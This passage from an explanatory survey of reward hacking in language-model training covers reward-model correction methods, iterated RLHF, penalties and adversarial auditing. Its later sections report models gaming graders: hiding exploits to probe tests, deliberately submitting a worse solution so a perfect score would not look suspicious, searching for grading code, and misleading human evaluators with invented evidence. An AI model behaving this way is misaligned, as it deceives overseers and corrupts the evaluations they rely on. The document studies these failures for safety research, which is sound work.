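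V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the distribution that supplies the labels. R is the largest factor by which any possible policy could raise a response's probability compared with that distribution. In the proof, the reward changes gradually from the corrected judge's score to the true reward. The regret depends on the error's variance under the policies that these rewards produce, and none of these variances can exceed R × V.

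The envelope minimizes the worst-case R, which follows from a theorem Yuri Shtarkov proved in coding theory in 1987. In the four-response example, R is 2.5 with the envelope and 91 with labels drawn directly from the trained policy.

Unlike the earlier bound, which used the average error on ordinary responses, this one uses the error on responses that optimization may lead to. But developers typically can't verify that the true reward is close to the judge. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the labels will make V small, because that depends on how well developers use them.

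### Eight labelled notes

In the main experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote medical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge scored how complete each note was and gave credit for vital signs such as blood pressure even when Qwen3-4B had invented them. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, labelled eight notes in place of a doctor. Another OpenAI model then used those labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The table shows the results after 128 training steps.

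| | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 0.658 | 1.0% |

When the editing model was given the envelope notes, it wrote instructions for the judge to give the lowest score for any invented vital sign. Its instructions based on ordinary notes only reduced or capped the score. The envelope labels prevented the hacking, but the gain in quality over the untrained model is well within the margin of error.

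A second experiment used 58 trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, so optimizing against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers lowered the error rate only to 33.5%, while using 256 envelope labels lowered it to 2.1%.

Each label in this experiment corrected the judge's score for only one answer, so the result mainly measures how quickly the labels reach the wrong answers. Covering every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

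### Repeated retraining

Many developers already train a policy, ask people to compare its responses, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this procedure with a gold model in place of human raters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from the reference policy. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, as long as each round restarted from the reference policy.

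Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. But a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, also did much better than the original. This suggests that the source of the comparisons matters, not just their number.

The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Continuing from the previous round's policy was risky because a badly overoptimized policy often failed to recover. Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues, so any bias in that model again counts as real quality.

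A single round of retraining amounts to labelling responses drawn directly from the policy trained on the faulty judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues compared this direct labelling with envelope sampling. After 64 training steps on the medical notes, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs with direct labelling, compared with 4 with envelope sampling and 29 with ordinary notes. Direct labelling and envelope sampling had 17 of their 24 selected notes in common across three runs, so this was a weak test of the difference between them. On the trivia questions, the error rate after 256 labels was 4.8% with direct labelling and 2.1% with envelope sampling.

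The envelope had a clear advantage in a simulation where the judge overrated four rare responses by different amounts. The trained policy concentrated on the most overrated one, so labels on its output corrected that error but not the other three. Using 64 envelope labels removed nearly all the regret. If real reward models have many errors of different sizes, this concentration on the largest error may explain why repeated retraining needs several rounds.

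Direct labelling can also miss good responses that the judge scores too low, because training moves the policy away from them. The envelope keeps some of these responses in the selection, but it still requires extra training because its first step is a training run against the uncorrected judge.

### New hacks in place of the old ones

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found that retraining a reward model on known hacks did not stop the hacking. They trained a policy to act as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 while the reward kept rising. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". In a separate run on creative writing, almost every story contained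 the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The researchers then built about 15,000 new comparisons in which a reply with none of the known hacks beat a reply with at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained against the retrained model again improved and then declined, mostly through different hacks.

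This repair was weaker than Wolf and colleagues', where the gold model that defined true quality also labelled the new comparisons. Here the winning reply only had to avoid the listed habits and score well under the old reward model, so it could still reflect that model's other errors.

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, changes the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes at most one new penalty. A second language model checks every response against the current penalties and subtracts 0.5 points for each one that applies. A penalty expires when it no longer applies to any response in the sample.

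| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peaks and greatly reduced the decline. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. But when Kimi-K3 graded it, the gap between the final scores was slightly larger, at 4.06 against 3.54.

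Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent a hack in advance, because the hack must appear in the responses before the language model can penalize it. This delay is a minor problem if the hack is starting too many replies with "Okay", but a bigger one if the hack does serious harm the first time it appears. The language model must also recognize the hack as undesirable, which is harder if the hack looks like good work.

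### Varying the reward without new information

Other methods make a reward harder to exploit without correcting it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge checks for each response. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To estimate true quality, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%.

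Rubric dropout leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick for satisfying one criterion doesn't raise the reward every time. Leaving out half the criteria raised the stronger judge's score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The peak scores changed much less, and scores still fell after the peak. On science questions, they fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

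Yang and colleagues show that, before the training algorithm rescales rewards, dropout multiplies each response's expected lead over the others by the same constant, so on average the reward still favours the same responses. Dropout makes the reward noisier for responses whose lead depends on a single criterion, which may slow the policy's progress toward narrow tricks. But if the judge wrongly credits a response on most of the criteria, it will also do so on a random half of them.

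### Attacking the reward model before training

Developers can also look for errors before the real training begins. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy to write responses that score above average under the target reward model and very low under a second one. Their method, Adv-RM, found flaws in three leading reward models, with success rates of 79% to 100% according to human evaluators. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Two of Nvidia's models gave high scores to text with gibberish in the middle and to answers without punctuation.

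The researchers added about 1,000 such responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response that had an above-average score and was labeled as the better of the two, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, but the best score in the test with a gold model rose only slightly. The full procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF.

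The added information comes from the second reward model, since no person labels the new examples. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

These results also help explain the mixed record of ensembles. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among adversarial ones (−0.70). Large disagreements can therefore identify bad responses, but penalizing small ones mostly adds noise.

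Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) pair the attacking policy with a detector in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. The detector learns to recognize exploitative responses from the reward model's internal features, then reduces their rewards during the real training. A detector trained in one domain helped suppress hacks in others, so it may catch some hacks that nobody has listed.

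### When overall accuracy is misleading

Before relying on a reward model, developers often check that it separates good results from bad ones and that training against it raises the policy's success rate. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) shows that a reward model can pass both checks even when training against it makes a particular failure more common. In the main experiment, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model scored its attempts from camera images. Training against that model raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6.

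The reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures had achieved very little, so they were easy to tell from successes. When compared with wrong-drawer failures alone, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

Under a weak KL-penalized search, a failure becomes more common if it outscores the average of the outcomes it can replace, even if it doesn't outscore success. Suppose that 70% of a language model's answers are poor and score 0, 15% are good and score 2, and 15% are padded and also score 2. With τ at 1, training raises the shares of good and padded answers from 15% to 38% each. This happens even though the reward model ranks good answers above the rest 91% of the time, counting ties as half.

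Developers can test a reward before training by grouping the policy's current responses by type and comparing the groups' average scores. Luo and colleagues tried this on a task in which a robot had to stack a particular cube, and predicted which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the wrong one. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but not in the other two.

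They also repaired the reward by editing the images so that objects the instruction didn't mention appeared in their original places. In the drawer task, training on the repaired reward raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The repair needed no labels, but someone had to suspect this kind of failure first. That failure was already common, at 14% of attempts, so a coverage penalty would have done little to discourage it.

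### Do extremal failures need different tools?

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in their curves to extremal failure, which shrinkage can't fix but other statistical methods may. One is experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing what to measure, which includes envelope sampling. Another is active learning, which means choosing new labels in light of earlier ones. Inverse propensity weighting is also a statistical method, and it can expose a false gain.

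Liu and colleagues note that optimizing the estimated reward changes which responses it has to cover. Better processing of the old data can't supply measurements of the new responses. Extremal failures need new measurements of the responses the search reaches and a model flexible enough to learn from them, rather than shrinkage.

Standard versions of active learning and experimental design can still fail if they rely on the faulty model. Active learning often labels the cases a model is least certain about. In the example with one faulty response in 10,000, the agent is equally uncertain about every response, so this rule would do no better than labelling at random.

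Experimental design has a similar weakness. With equally noisy measurements, the most efficient way to estimate the slope of a line through the origin is to take every measurement at the highest level, t = 1. In the treatment example, this would reveal the zero outcome immediately, but the fitted slope would be zero and the analyst would conclude that the treatment never works. Only measurements at both ordinary and extreme levels would show that the straight line is wrong.

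## What changes when the model can anticipate or mislead its grader?

The remedies so far assume that the errors in a reward, even rare ones or ones that every reward model shares, don't change in response to what developers do about them. A model that can anticipate its grader can respond, by behaving well where it expects a check or by writing answers that fool the checker.

### Accident or intent

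Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure adversarial only when an agent with different goals breaks the link between the metric and the designer's goal. The agent may have had its own goal from the start and exploited the designer's use of the metric for selection. Or the designer's incentive may give the agent a new goal. They call this second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding cobras for the reward.

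A hiring example can illustrate their model of the first case. A firm hires the applicants with the best test scores, but the test overrates half the applicants and underrates the rest. Half of the applicants are friends of a recruiter, who wants the firm to hire them. The recruiter sends the firm only overrated friends and underrated strangers. Friends make up half of this list, as they would in a random sample, so nothing looks wrong. But the firm then hires mostly friends, because choosing by test score favours overrated applicants.

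Blind optimization involves no agent that anticipates or misleads its grader, since reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common whether or not the policy represents a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Other researchers use "adversarial" more loosely. Bukharin and colleagues, for example, applied the word to a search for responses that one reward model overrates, although the searching policy had no aim beyond the one they gave it.

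An agent that plans to exploit its reward can look the same from outside as a blind policy that training has pushed into the same behavior. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an essay about how training selects for patterns of reasoning, imagines a health assistant rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. It might end up threatening the user into constant exercise because it planned to, or because training reinforced a series of small accidents that each raised the reward. If developers add a correction, a blind policy needs further training to find a way around it, while a planning agent may find one by thinking about it.

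### Which statistical assumption breaks

Afrin and Shihab's limit on how much a panel of judges overrates the selected response, √(2v log K), applies to K candidates from a fixed distribution on which the errors average zero. They extend it to adaptive search, in which earlier scores influence the next response. Let z be the error in the judges' mean score for the next response. The limit still holds if, for every number λ,

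average of e^(λz), given everything tried so far ≤ e^(λ²v/2)

This condition requires the next error to average zero and have a light tail, even given every earlier response and score. The search may use that history to find better answers, as long as the history doesn't help it find larger errors. If the condition holds, the selected response is on average at most 2√(2v log K) worse than the best candidate.

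Ordinary optimization can already violate this condition. Suppose a search keeps rewriting its best response so far. Each rewrite leaves the quality unchanged and moves the score up or down by 0.1 points with equal probability, and the search keeps only the rewrites that raise the score. After 1,000 attempts, the response is overrated by about 50 points. If the condition held and the errors had variance 1, the limit would be 3.7 points.

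In the earlier model, where one response in 10,000 receives 20 undeserved points, random sampling takes 10,000 draws on average to find one. An agent that knows which feature earns the points can include it in its first answer. For a single response the limit is zero, because log 1 is zero, but this answer still receives the 20 undeserved points. Its error isn't a random draw, because the agent wrote the answer to produce it.

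Even the correct posterior for that model fails against such an agent. A chooser who knows about the 20-point error distrusts any score above about 10.9. An agent that knows this and can control the size of the error can add only 10 points to an average response. The chooser values a score of 10 at 5, above the 3.1 it expects from the best ordinary response among 100,000, so it picks the inflated response, which is worth zero. The posterior fails because it is based on how errors arose before the agent began choosing them to exploit the chooser's beliefs.

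Both kinds of behaviour have occurred. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

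### Whom is the model trying to please?

A model whose goal is a high score behaves the same as one whose goal is to help, as long as the grader rewards help. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one way of building a list in Python and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on the grader.

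The documents had to set two authorities against each other. In an earlier version with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred a certain style, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style. When the documents set two authorities in conflict, the method correctly identified which authority the researchers had trained each of three test models to please.

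They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Later snapshots sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, averaged over 14 coding tests. Choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. In a further test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

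| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion. It broke its promise much less often when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. So it could keep its promise, but whether it did depended mostly on what it thought would score well.

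These results come close to the strict definition of adversarial failure. The grader's approval acts as a goal that competes with the developers' goals, and training appears to have strengthened it, as in a cobra effect. The test can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining, and it measures behaviour only on the kinds of task the researchers used. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the score-chasing of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", which suggests that many cases lie between accident and intent.

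The effect may not be general either. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One negative result on a different model doesn't contradict the o3 measurements, but it means reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

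If a model does seek reward, the repairs in the previous section become less reliable. Developers normally find a hack, penalize it and retrain. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may only update the model's beliefs about what graders penalize, without changing its underlying preference for reward. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader's judgments also scores as well as an honest model throughout training, so training creates no pressure for it to change.

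### When training should make such traits spread

Several papers from late 2026 borrow from evolutionary biology to predict which traits training will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a small policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones. A trait could not spread if none of the available actions displayed it, no matter how strongly it would have correlated with reward.

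*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for the speed of this process. If a behaviour appears in a share f of responses, and its rewards lie g standard deviations above the alternatives, then

rate of change of log(f/(1 − f)) ≈ constant × g × f × (1 − f)

How fast the behaviour spreads depends strongly on how common it is at the start. With a fixed advantage g, a behaviour that begins in 1% of responses takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as one that begins in 10%, and one that begins in 0.1% takes about 76 times as long. A model that almost never reasons about its grader could therefore go through a long training run without becoming a reward-seeker, even if such reasoning always earned more reward.

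*Physics of RL* argues that a behavior that starts out rare could still take over if the training tasks are varied. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one task is reinforced only there, but working out what the grader checks can help on all 100. If practice at this on one task carries over to the others, every task reinforces the habit. In the essay's simulations, even a very rare tendency to seek reward came to dominate once the tasks were varied enough, though rarer tendencies needed more variety.

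This toy model makes unrealistic assumptions, which the essay lists. It sorts every response into reward-seeking or not, and it assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help the reward-seeker. It also requires reward-seeking to give an advantage on average and to transfer at least as well as ordinary skills. One commenter objected that thinking about the grader takes extra computation, so if it only adds to skills the trained model needs anyway, training should favour the skills alone.

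In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, set out to test such arguments with measurements. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training procedures and models. Such measurements could show whether varied training really favours reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* suggests. If it does, that would be a problem for developers, because varied training is also a standard way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

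### When the human grader is fooled

A model can mislead its grader without understanding it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, and ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes for each program. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

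After the question-answering model was trained against two different reward models, approval of its answers rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points after training. Correctness barely improved on either task. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence for its answers. On the programming task, the reward required programs to pass only the two simplest tests, to imitate the few simple tests that people tend to write. The trained model produced faulty programs that passed all the tests its evaluators wrote, and its code was harder to read.

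A later replication attempt casts doubt on how this came about. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't assess whether an answer was correct. Since the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly either, it could improve only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues supplied full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward rose with it.

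They repeated only one of the three set-ups, and not the part with human evaluators. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole original result. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in production systems that optimized for users' approval. The original study still shows that a model can learn to write answers that fool people who have the evidence in front of them. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model when everyone involved has enough information.

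Misled graders also undermine the advice to collect labels on the kinds of responses the policy moves toward, because people may judge those responses least accurately. With one of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' study, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% before training to 58.5% after it, which is worse than chance. If every rater independently had a 58.5% chance of being wrong, the majority of 101 raters would be wrong about 96% of the time. Real answers vary in how misleading they are, but when an answer misleads most raters, collecting more labels of the same kind makes the wrong verdict more certain.

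The raters then share an error, as reward models can, and their agreement doesn't reveal it. Developers whose formal target is the raters' approval would even consider the training a success. Correcting the error requires graders that can detect what the policy hides, such as people with more time or, for programs, a full set of tests.

### What models of an adversary have to assume

Statisticians and economists have long studied adversaries. Their methods handle agents that respond to a metric, but each method must assume something about the agent.

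Strategic classification is the part of machine learning theory that deals with people who change their behaviour to get a better decision. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone with a genuine credit score of at least 60, and every applicant can add up to 10 points through tricks that don't make repayment more likely. The bank can raise its cut-off to 70, which everyone with a genuine score of at least 60 can reach and nobody else can. But if some applicants can add 10 points and others only 2, the new cut-off rejects people in the second group with genuine scores between 60 and 68. A cut-off of 62 would treat the second group correctly but admit people in the first group with genuine scores as low as 52.

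The bank therefore has to know what applicants want, which tricks they can use, and how much money or effort each trick takes. The money and effort matter most, because they limit how much applicants can change what the bank sees. A language model may face almost no such limit, since an invented quotation takes no more effort to write than a real one. Developers also can't list its tricks in advance.

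In game theory, developers can replace the natural cost with a penalty. If an undetected hack earns 1 point and a detected one loses 9, hacking lowers the model's expected score once developers check more than a tenth of all responses at random. This threshold holds only if the check finds every hack and the model can't tell which responses developers will check. A model that can fool the checker breaks the first condition. The second requires developers to keep their selection secret, which is hard if the model searches for it. In the tests that Højmark and colleagues built to detect reward-seeking, snapshots of o3 searched for or opened the grading code in up to a third of runs.

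Robust optimization needs only a limit on the errors, with no assumption about the adversary's goal. For example, Huang and colleagues' coverage guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the errors within such a limit.

Someone still has to measure the errors, and the guarantee assumes that the adversary can't influence the measurement. A model that recognizes a test can behave well on it without behaving well elsewhere. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 decided that a conflict between the grader's preferences and the users' was a test, and wrote the code that users would want.
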